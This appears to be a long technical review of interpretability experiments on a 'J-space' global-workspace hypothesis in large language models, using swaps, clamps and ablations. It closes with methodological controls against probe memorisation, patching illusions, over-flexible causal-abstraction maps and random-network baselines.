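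However, the argument has a gap, because the effect of a swap depends on the difference between the two coordinates. At an early layer of the workspace band, "8" and "6" may both have coordinates near zero, so exchanging them changes almost nothing. "Spider" may already have a coordinate of 2 while "ant" has 0. Exchanging those two moves the activation by $2(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$, which also adds any "6" contained in the vector for "ant". The answer swap could therefore start working later because there was almost nothing to exchange earlier. A stricter control would add a fixed amount of "6" at the early layers, subtract the same amount of "8", and check whether the answer changed. The amount would be proportional to the measured overlap.

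Arithmetic provides a test that doesn't depend on timing. When Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 both appear in the J-space. The researchers replaced each of them with 63:

| Swap | Implied calculation | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

In each case, the implied answer went from a negligible probability to the model's first choice. A hidden answer in the vector for 63 could not easily explain this. Swapping in 63 led to 70 at one step of the calculation and 133 at another, so the model must have applied different later steps to it. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 made the corresponding answer more likely, but not enough to displace 49.

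This is the best evidence against the hidden-answer explanation, but it comes from a single calculation in one model. The explanation has not been ruled out in Qwen 3.6 27B. Two-hop swaps at first seemed to have a weak effect there, but Nanda's team found that swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If he is right, the same prompts would be a poor test in any model, and a replication needs questions whose answers cannot be guessed from the intermediate's direction.

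### A probe made without the lens

Like the first naming experiment, the two-hop results so far show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but not that other directions for the same concept would do worse. So for 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers computed a separate probe for the unstated concept. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Varying the questions also makes the probe less likely to encode an answer along with the concept, because the answer to any one question should mostly average out.

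They split each probe into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. The results appear below beside those of the earlier naming experiment:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming: target in the top five | Two-hop: implied answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
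| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

On two-hop prompts, the J-space component of the probe worked as well as the J-lens vectors. The J-lens had therefore identified a small part of an independently computed direction that accounted for most of the direction's effect on the answer. The first-order argument that made the naming result unsurprising does not apply here, because the model had to output something other than the swapped concept.

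The remainder, which is the larger part of the probe, was far more effective in reasoning than in naming, even though the two-hop criterion was stricter. It changed more than a quarter of the answers, so it contains information that the model can use. This result doesn't explain how that information affects the answer.

### What the clamp establishes

A small calculation shows how clamping separates two routes. Let $r$ be the strength of a new concept in the remainder, and suppose that the next layers copy half of it into the J-space, where its strength is $j = 0.5r$. The score of the new answer depends strongly on $j$ and slightly on $r$ itself:

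$$\text{score} = 2j + 0.1r$$

Raising $r$ by 1 raises the score by 1.1, but by only 0.1 if we hold $j$ at its original value. Holding $j$ fixed blocks the indirect route through the J-space and leaves the direct route open. Mediation here means that most of the effect disappears when we block the indirect route.

In the experiment on the 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the coordinates of the tokens that made up the probe's J-space component, plus the token for the concept's name if it was not already included. The success rate of swaps using the remainder fell from 28% to 6%, so most of those successes required some change in the clamped coordinates. This suggests that later layers take the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where it then affects the answer. That would also be a partial clue to how concepts enter the J-space, although the experiment does not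 identify which components write them there.

The answers in the remaining 6% may have changed through a route that bypasses the J-space. But the researchers clamped only a limited list of tokens, so the concept could also have entered through J-lens vectors for tokens not on the list, such as another form of the word or its name in another language. If so, the figures understate how much of the effect the J-space mediates.

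A more serious complication is that clamping the coordinates to their original values keeps the old concept in as well as keeping the new one out. Suppose a swap replaces China with France in the remainder. The clamped J-space still represents China at every layer, so any direct effect of the remainder on the answer must overcome a strong signal for China. That effect could make the French answer considerably more likely without making it the top answer, and the trial would count as a failure. The fall to 6% therefore does not show that the direct effect is almost zero. Reporting how much the French answer's probability changes under the clamp would help, as would clamping the coordinates to a neutral value.

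The J-space swap creates the opposite conflict, in which the J-space represents France while the remainder, at least initially, still represents China. The answer follows the J-space in 61% of these trials. When the clamp reverses the roles, the answer follows the remainder in only 6%. The comparison is imperfect because later layers can update the remainder after the J-space swap. Even so, when the two parts disagree, the J-space influences these answers much more than its 10–15% share of the variance would suggest.

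Butlin and colleagues take the swaps as evidence that earlier J-space contents shape later ones, as reasoning requires. But each swap changes one concept and measures the effect on one answer, so the swaps cannot show whether the J-space works as a single system, with everything in it at a given moment jointly influencing what comes next.

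## Which tasks need the workspace and which do not

A workspace should matter when the model has to report information or use it in an unusual way, and make little difference when a well-practised routine is enough. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind of processing flexible and the second automatic. If disturbing the J-space harmed every task equally, we would have no reason to think of it as more than ordinary activation, because any large enough change to a model's activations will damage its answers.

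Nanda suggests why training might divide the work this way. If many parts of the model produce or use the concept of basketball, sharing one direction for it is efficient. But if one component reads the concept only from one other component, the two can use a private direction, and editing the shared direction would not affect them.

### One language, four tasks

The cleanest way to test whether a task needs the workspace is to keep the information fixed and vary what the model does with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, at the question's tokens.

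When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and applied a swap from Spanish to French, it said that the language was French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in the language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of inserted sentences hardly changed.

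"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks. So the concept was in the J-space while the model continued the passage, but the continuation did not depend on its presence there. The tutorial *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, and the swap disrupts only one of them.

The swap did not change the passage, though, and nearly every word of a Spanish passage is evidence that it is Spanish. Attention heads can copy that evidence forward when the model writes the next word, and each new Spanish word adds more. The model may also have detected the French sentence while reading it, at unedited positions. So continuation and detection do not need the language's name at the question tokens, but the J-space could still have contributed at earlier positions. Extending the swap to the whole passage would test this.

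### A count that appears on demand

A second experiment uses information that is normally absent from the J-space. When text has line breaks at a fixed width, a model must track the number of characters in a line to know where the next break belongs. The researchers used eleven such passages and asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue the text with suitable line breaks, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number.

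In one passage, the model broke the line at about the right column without any number appearing in the J-lens readout. When it had to state the count, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When it had to give the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number. The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The stated count became "65" and the first letter became "S", but the line break did not move.

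The first-letter question is the most informative of the three because the model never had to say the number, so the numbers in the J-space were not just preparation for saying it. The swap was not exact, since 46 should have become 66. In a related test, the readout contained several neighbouring counts at once, which might explain the error.

The unchanged line break is weak evidence that line breaking bypasses the J-space, because no count was active and the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The case for that claim rests instead on the absence of numbers from the readout. The language experiment avoids this problem, since the concept was active and the swap did alter the activation, yet the continuation stayed the same.

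We saw earlier that the label "adjective" enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. The researchers found the same pattern for tense, dialect, tone and other properties. For example, the model correctly predicted "colour" as the next word of a passage in British spelling, even though the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions in the readout. When the model had to name the dialect instead, the name appeared at several positions.

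### Holding a thought while copying

If the J-space serves flexible thought, instructions should be able to change what it contains. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 during the earlier copying test, the readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". When it was told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, the readout at the end of a 40-character line contained "forty", along with near misses such as 39 and 41.

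In these tests, however, the prompt often names the thing to think about, and reading the name might be enough to activate it. So Gurnee and colleagues compared several kinds of instruction, counting how often the target reached the top of the readout at any layer and position. These are the results for naming a category and for mental arithmetic:

| Instruction | Target in the J-space |
|---|---|
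| No mention of the target | Almost never |
| A bare mention, with no instruction | On most trials |
| "Concentrate on X" | Only modestly more often than after a bare mention |
| "Do not think about X" | About as often as after a bare mention |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention, but above zero |

Most of the effect of telling the model to concentrate on the target therefore comes from simply mentioning it. The last row is better evidence for control, because the prompt there also contains the target but the model keeps it out of the J-space more often. Telling the model not to think of the target does not keep it out, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Results on the counting task were less regular. On Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording of the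 instruction.

Nanda's team reproduced directed modulation on Qwen 3.6 27B with what Nanda calls moderate success. He was surprised that it worked and says he has no good hypothesis for how it works.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

These tests do not show whether instructions change only the J-space or the model's representations in general. To find out, the researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They ran similar tests for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each.

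They took two measurements at the tokens of the example. The first was how strongly the J-lens indicated the imagined property, such as "python". The second used a probe for the property itself, fitted to the difference between real examples with and without it. They removed the probe's J-space component so that it measured only what lay outside J-space.

The instruction typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples of the property, such as Python code, moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

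The model can thus represent a property without its name entering the J-space, and the name can enter without the model processing the text as though it had the property. But the researchers fitted the probe to real examples, so it may respond mainly to features of the text, such as Python's keywords and punctuation, which no instruction can put into JavaScript code. A different direction outside the J-space might represent "code that I should imagine is Python", and this probe would probably miss it. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude has trouble modulating patterns outside the J-space, which is a broader claim than this test can support. A probe fitted to imagined properties instead of real ones would be a fairer test.

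### Removing the most active contents

These experiments all concern a few concepts chosen in advance. To find out which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues ablated its most active contents. At each token position and every layer in a chosen range, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each.

The researchers did not remove a token's vector if that token was among the model's ten most likely outputs at that position in an undisturbed run. Without this exception, they might have removed "Paris" just as the model was about to output it, and the failure would not have been evidence about reasoning.

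The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. As a control, the researchers removed random directions over the medium range. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. On text resembling the pretraining data, the ablation changed the model's next-token prediction much less at most positions.

When the ablation did change the model's prediction in ordinary text, the model had often needed to infer something from the context. In one case it had to infer the topic of a clinical paper, and in another a botanist's nationality from the name of a species. After the ablation, the model still wrote plausible text, but defaulted to a generic continuation.

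The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison:

| Result of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); finding the odd one out; copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD); classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions; trivia questions without options (TriviaQA); completing analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher; summarising; translating; writing sonnets |
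| Depends on the form of the answer | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), which held up much better with written working than with direct answers |

The mathematics problems are the most useful comparison because they are the same in both versions. When the model writes out its working, attention heads can retrieve each intermediate result from the text. When it has to answer at once, it must hold those results internally, and Gurnee and colleagues think it holds them in the J-space.

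Anthropic's summary says that Claude "still interacted normally" without its J-space, but this depends on how much the researchers removed. In separate experiments on descriptive writing, they ablated vectors only in layers L38 to L54, because removing more vectors or including later layers tended to make the responses less coherent.

### Are the failing tasks flexible, or just harder?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse, classify and extract text without its J-space but can no longer form abstract descriptions of a context and generate new content from them. The test results also fit a simpler explanation. The five tasks on which performance held up all involve picking from a few options or copying something from the prompt, while the seven on which it fell below Haiku 4.5's all require an answer that the prompt does not contain.

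Some of the results fit the simpler account better. The model could still find the odd one out, which seems to require an abstract description of what the other items have in common, but it failed to complete analogies, which also depend on a relation between words. Trivia questions usually require only one-step recall, which the researchers list among the automatic tasks. But performance fell on TriviaQA and not on MMLU, which also requires a lot of factual knowledge. One difference is that MMLU supplies the right answer as an option, so the model only has to recognise it.

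Choosing might survive an ablation better than generating for several reasons, whether or not a workspace is involved. If a model gives the correct label for a review a probability of 99%, that probability can fall a long way before the model picks a different label. The exception for likely outputs also favours tasks with a few fixed answers, because the vectors for "A", "B", "C" and "D" will usually be exempt when the model chooses between them. And errors accumulate over long answers. If the ablation gave each token a 1% chance of a serious error, a one-token label would avoid one 99% of the time, but a 150-token sonnet would do so only 22% of the time.

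Length cannot be the whole explanation, however. The ablated model failed at two-hop and trivia questions, even though their answers are short. It did better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though the working is much longer. Some open-ended writing also held up. Ablating L38 to L54 while the model wrote short stories only slightly lowered a grader's scores for quality.

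Difficulty is harder to rule out. The mathematics comparison holds the problem constant, but writing out the steps also makes each forward pass easier. The comparison shows that the ablation does the most harm when the model has to do a lot in one pass. Any damage to the middle layers might have that effect, and the comparison with Haiku 4.5 does not rule this out. Running the random-direction control on all fourteen tasks would help, because if difficulty explains the results, generic damage should produce the same division between tasks.

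### Tests with matched answers

Other experiments avoid some of these problems by keeping the form of the answer the same. In one, the prompt hints at a country, for example with a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model then has to name either that country or a different one.

The researchers used 63 prompts, each with one version in which the model had to name an implied concept and another in which it had to avoid that concept. The intact model handled both versions well. After the researchers ablated the concept's J-lens vector at L38 to L54, the model could still name the concept when it was supposed to, but when it was supposed to avoid the concept, it named it about five times as often as before. An edit of equal size to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Overriding an obvious answer is a good example of flexible control, and in this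 test it depended on the J-space, while giving the obvious answer did not.

Ablating the same vector at L75 to L92 made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. Naming a concept therefore depends on the J-space in the late layers but not in the early part of the workspace band. Whether a task needs the J-space can vary with layer depth.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test, based on a conditioning experiment. People and animals can learn to associate two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the connection, but learning across a gap of a second or two seems to require awareness. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. For example, "river" always comes last when "violin" comes first. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at supplying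 the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The answer is the same word in both cases, although a longer gap may also make the task harder.

### Smaller models

An informal replication on open models did not find selectivity. *JLence*, a software project that reimplements the method on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeated the swap from Spanish to French. The models changed their answer about the language, as Claude did, but they also continued the passage in French.

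Its ablation of Gemma 2 9B compared the J-space with a random set of directions of the same size:

| What the project removed | Fall in multi-step reasoning | Fall in automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| J-space directions | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The project counts this as a failure because both ablations harmed reasoning about equally. In the table, removing the J-space harmed reasoning more than automatic abilities, while removing random directions harmed automatic abilities more. This hints at selectivity, but it is weak evidence because the comparison used only one random set, and the pattern could easily be a property of that set.

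*JLence* attributes the negative result mainly to model size. The methods also differed. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the project removed one fixed set of 40 directions everywhere, while Gurnee and colleagues chose ten active vectors at each position. The replication therefore doesn't refute the result for Claude, but it also doesn't support assuming that the division between flexible and automatic tasks exists in every language model.

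### No rule for new tasks

Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses its J-space when the context determines which later computation needs an intermediate result, and bypasses it when the result always goes to the same computation. This explains the line-width experiment well. To place a line break, the model always passes the character count to the same computation, whereas someone could ask for the count's first letter, its double or its name in French, which each require a different computation.

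The proposal's implications for translation and trivia are much less clear. Claude has had extensive practice at both, and neither obviously requires it to pass a result along an unfamiliar route. The paper acknowledges that it cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will engage the J-space, and suggests that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. That definition would be consistent, but calling a task automatic would then no longer explain why the model could still do it after the ablation.

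For a real test, researchers would have to classify the tasks before running the ablation. They could start by giving the model the same trivia questions with and without answer options, using only questions that the intact model answers equally well both ways. If the ablated model failed only without the options, the need to generate an answer would explain the result better than a difference between flexible and automatic thought.

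## How an intervention can mislead, and the controls against it

A successful swap shows that an edit changed the model's answer, but not that the model was using what the researchers edited. Interpretability researchers argued about this problem long before the J-space, first over probes and then over interventions. Most of the controls needed to support a workspace claim come from those disputes.

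### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can read information that the model never uses. It can also succeed with little help from the model, because a flexible classifier with enough training examples may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. A probe that only learns each word's usual part of speech, such as verb for "walk", will score well on this task, regardless of what ELMo's vectors encode about the rest of the sentence.

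To measure how much a probe can memorise, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so the probe can learn the task only by memorising tags word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
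|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the large neural network does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

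The control task has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading result from the control. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word's identity, which a language model's vectors certainly contain.

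Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probes. The better recent versions target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict the label. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

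The J-lens doesn't learn from labels, so it can't memorise them. Control tasks matter more for the labelled probes that researchers use alongside it, and Rahbar's shuffled labels in the Ignition Index served as such a control. But even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is available, so researchers still have to intervene to test whether the model uses it.

### Two inert directions that change the output together

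Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can appear to find a feature that the model doesn't use. They studied subspace patching, which copies only one direction of an activation from run A into run B. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Take a model whose activations contain two numbers. One input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(-1, 0)$. The rest of the model reads only the second number, so the output is 0 for both inputs. Now patch the second activation from the first along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

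$$(-1,\ 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\ 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\ 1)$$

The output moves from 0 to 1 because $v$ combines two directions, one for each number. The inputs differ in the first number, but the model never uses it, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. The second number could affect the output but never varies without the patch, so they call its direction dormant. Patching along $v$ copies the difference between the inputs from the disconnected direction into the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the change in output would wrongly conclude that the model stores this difference along $v$ and uses it.

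Three checks expose the problem. Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0, which would be odd if part of that activation carried a signal that the model uses. Removing the disconnected part of $v$ leaves the direction $(0, 1)$, and patching along it does nothing because both inputs have the value 0 there. The patched activation $(0, 1)$ is also off the line that contains the natural activations.

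Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, when it completed sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, and that heads in later layers read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

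The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as though the names had changed places. They searched in the MLP block and, separately, in the residual stream after it. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and higher values reverse it:

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
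|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect remains in both checks. The first check is only approximate there, because the researchers found no direction disconnected from every later component. They instead removed the part disconnected from three of the name-reading heads.

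They expect such directions to exist in most MLP blocks between two communicating components. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. When they replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and it had an even stronger effect, which nothing the block had learned could explain.

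The problem also affects edits to stored facts. Patching one direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 XL could change the city where the model places the Eiffel Tower, but the effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part. Such patches are nearly equivalent to a well-known way of editing a model's weights. This could explain why other researchers had managed to overwrite facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

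### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how a network distributes information.

The two-number model shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. We can also describe an activation $(a, b)$ by $p = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which makes the output $(p - q)/\sqrt{2}$. On both natural inputs, $p$ equals $q$. In this description, the model carries the difference between the inputs along $v$, but a second channel always cancels it. The patch changes one channel without the other. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description. But Makelov and colleagues doubt that strong features which cancel almost exactly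 are common, and the success with random weights supports them, since it would be strange for every idle MLP block to contain a pair of carefully balanced channels.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can lead us to reject a good direction. In their example, taken from Makelov and colleagues, an input $x$ gives the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third number carries the input. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the part of that direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. If we patch with that vector from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the expected change.

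This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which makes the patched output exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. The example doesn't show that the test works either, because the supposedly illusory direction in this network also passes after rescaling. When the output is a single number, the influential parts of all directions that affect it differ only in length and sign.

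Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 Small gets the task right 91.6% of the time, and the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of its predictions, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a single component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the search for each fact used one pair of prompts and could overfit it. They want researchers to train a direction on many examples and test it on others. Makelov and colleagues had done this in the names experiment, with new names and sentence templates.

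### Are J-lens swaps exposed?

J-lens swaps avoid the standard version of this problem. They act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend working, and nobody trains the J-lens vectors to make an edit succeed. Each vector is a row of $W_U J_\ell$, so it is at right angles to every direction that $J_\ell$ maps to zero and has no part that the output ignores on average. In the two-number model, the lens would return $(0, 1)$. Both natural activations are 0 along that vector, so a swap would change nothing. Makelov and colleagues tested a comparable direction in GPT-2 Small, the gradient of the name-reading heads' attention. It kept nearly all of its effect when they removed the disconnected part (106.5%, down from 111.5%).

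But this protection holds only on average. Suppose that in many other contexts the first number makes the model output "spider", so the J-lens vector for "spider" is $(1, 0)$, and the one for "ant" is $(0, 1)$. In the current prompt, only the second number affects the output. Swapping the two concepts turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ and changes the output, even though "spider" had no influence on it. The change comes entirely from adding "ant".

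The control is to remove the source concept without adding anything. Here that gives $(0, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0, which shows that the model wasn't using "spider". In the comparison of lenses, removing the hidden concept's J-lens direction did change Claude's output on two-hop questions, so this explanation probably doesn't account for most of those results. Injection experiments such as the one with "lightning" lack this control because they only add a concept.

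A swap can also produce an activation that the model would never produce on its own. After "ant" replaces "spider" in the J-space, most of the activation still comes from a prompt about spiders. Later layers may respond to this mixture in ways that reveal little about how they normally work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses swaps of equal size inside and outside the J-space, which makes the comparison fairer, but both swaps could still be equally unnatural. It would help to check that the new strength of "ant" falls within the range that occurs when the model reads about ants. It would also help to patch in the entire activation from a real prompt about ants. If that failed where the swap succeeded, the swap would resemble the MLP patch in GPT-2 Small.

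Generic damage is easier to exclude, because researchers can test whether other disturbances of the same size have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they asked three Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness. Ablating the J-space made the models use far less experiential language, while control perturbations of the same size left their writing close to normal. This control doesn't cover the fourteen-task comparison, where damage could still explain part of the pattern.

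A small edit can also have a large effect without a workspace. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) changed between 1 and 64 neurons in the attention heads of three open models, fewer than 0.1% of the total. This was typically enough to make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to French, without any examples in the prompt, and often worked as well as giving it ten examples. An optimiser chose the neurons separately for each task, and nothing suggests that the different sets form one shared system. The J-space's small size is therefore weak evidence of a workspace by itself. Gurnee and colleagues provide stronger evidence by fixing the J-lens vectors in advance and using the same ones for very different tasks.

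Ernst and colleagues also give a reason to test every edit directly. They first ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, a first-order approximation like the J-lens. Even among the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for one task, some made the correct answer less likely.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interventions can also mislead when researchers test the broader claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "find the animal, then look up its legs". Researchers often test such claims through causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, change both in the same way, and check whether the outputs still agree. The alignment map is the function that specifies which part of the activations corresponds to each variable. A linear alignment map rotates the activations into new coordinates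 and assigns some of them to each variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The theorem has five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
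- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain how this is possible. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activation and return another activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then works as a lookup table, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes.

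Sutter and colleagues found such maps even for networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. A non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task only at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely, although they sometimes scored higher than the model.

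The maps failed on test sentences with names absent from the training sentences. This makes the result less alarming, because a test on new material would have revealed the lookup table. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role, but they offer no principled rule for how complex a map may be.

J-lens swaps involve very little of this freedom. The map is linear, each swap uses two vectors, and the researchers compute both vectors before they know which algorithm they will test. They do choose the layers and sometimes the strength of the edit, so it is still worth making those choices on one set of questions and testing them on another. The objection would apply much more strongly to a future workspace found by training a large network. It already applies to some extent to the oracle lens, which uses trained models to select the phrases that describe an activation.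 A convincing reconstruction from the oracle lens would need support from interventions on concepts that were not used in training.

### Readable features in an untrained network

Finally, a method may return sensible results for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They randomised all the weights in some copies and kept the trained embeddings and unembedding in others.

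A language model wrote an explanation of when each feature activates, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text were ones that activate the feature. The feature's score measured how accurate those judgments were. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models and narrower in large ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a further control, which replaced a word's embedding with new random noise each time the word appeared.

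A random network can score well because its input already has structure. Most words are absent from most passages, and random layers may preserve that pattern well enough for an autoencoder to find it. But features in the random networks tended to respond to only one token or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens as depth increased, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

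Recognisable words in a J-lens readout are not evidence of a workspace. An untrained transformer still adds each layer's output to the residual stream, so the current word's embedding remains there throughout. If the unembedding uses the same vectors as the embeddings, a lens could plausibly return words from the prompt without any learned computation. Finding "spider" in the readout for a question that never mentions spiders is better evidence, since untrained layers cannot infer it.

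An untrained network also can't answer the question about legs, so it can't pass a test that requires the answer to change from 8 to 6. An untrained control is more informative for the structural measurements, which don't depend on correct answers. Occupancy, similarity between layers and the sharp transitions between mixed words could be partly due to the architecture. To find out, researchers could keep a model's trained embeddings and unembedding, randomise the layers in between, fit a new J-lens and repeat the measurements. This check matters because Rahbar found high Ignition Index values for Pythia-410M almost from the start of training.

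### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control that would exclude it | Has a published workspace study run it? |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable, but the model doesn't use it | Remove or swap it and check for the predicted change in the answer | Yes. Gurnee and colleagues found both outcomes for "Spanish", depending on the task |
| The edit pushes the model into an unnatural state | Keep the edit within the concept's natural range, remove the source concept alone, and patch in a whole activation from a real prompt | In part. Gurnee and colleagues removed hidden concepts on two-hop questions and compared edits of equal size, but equal size doesn't make an edit natural |
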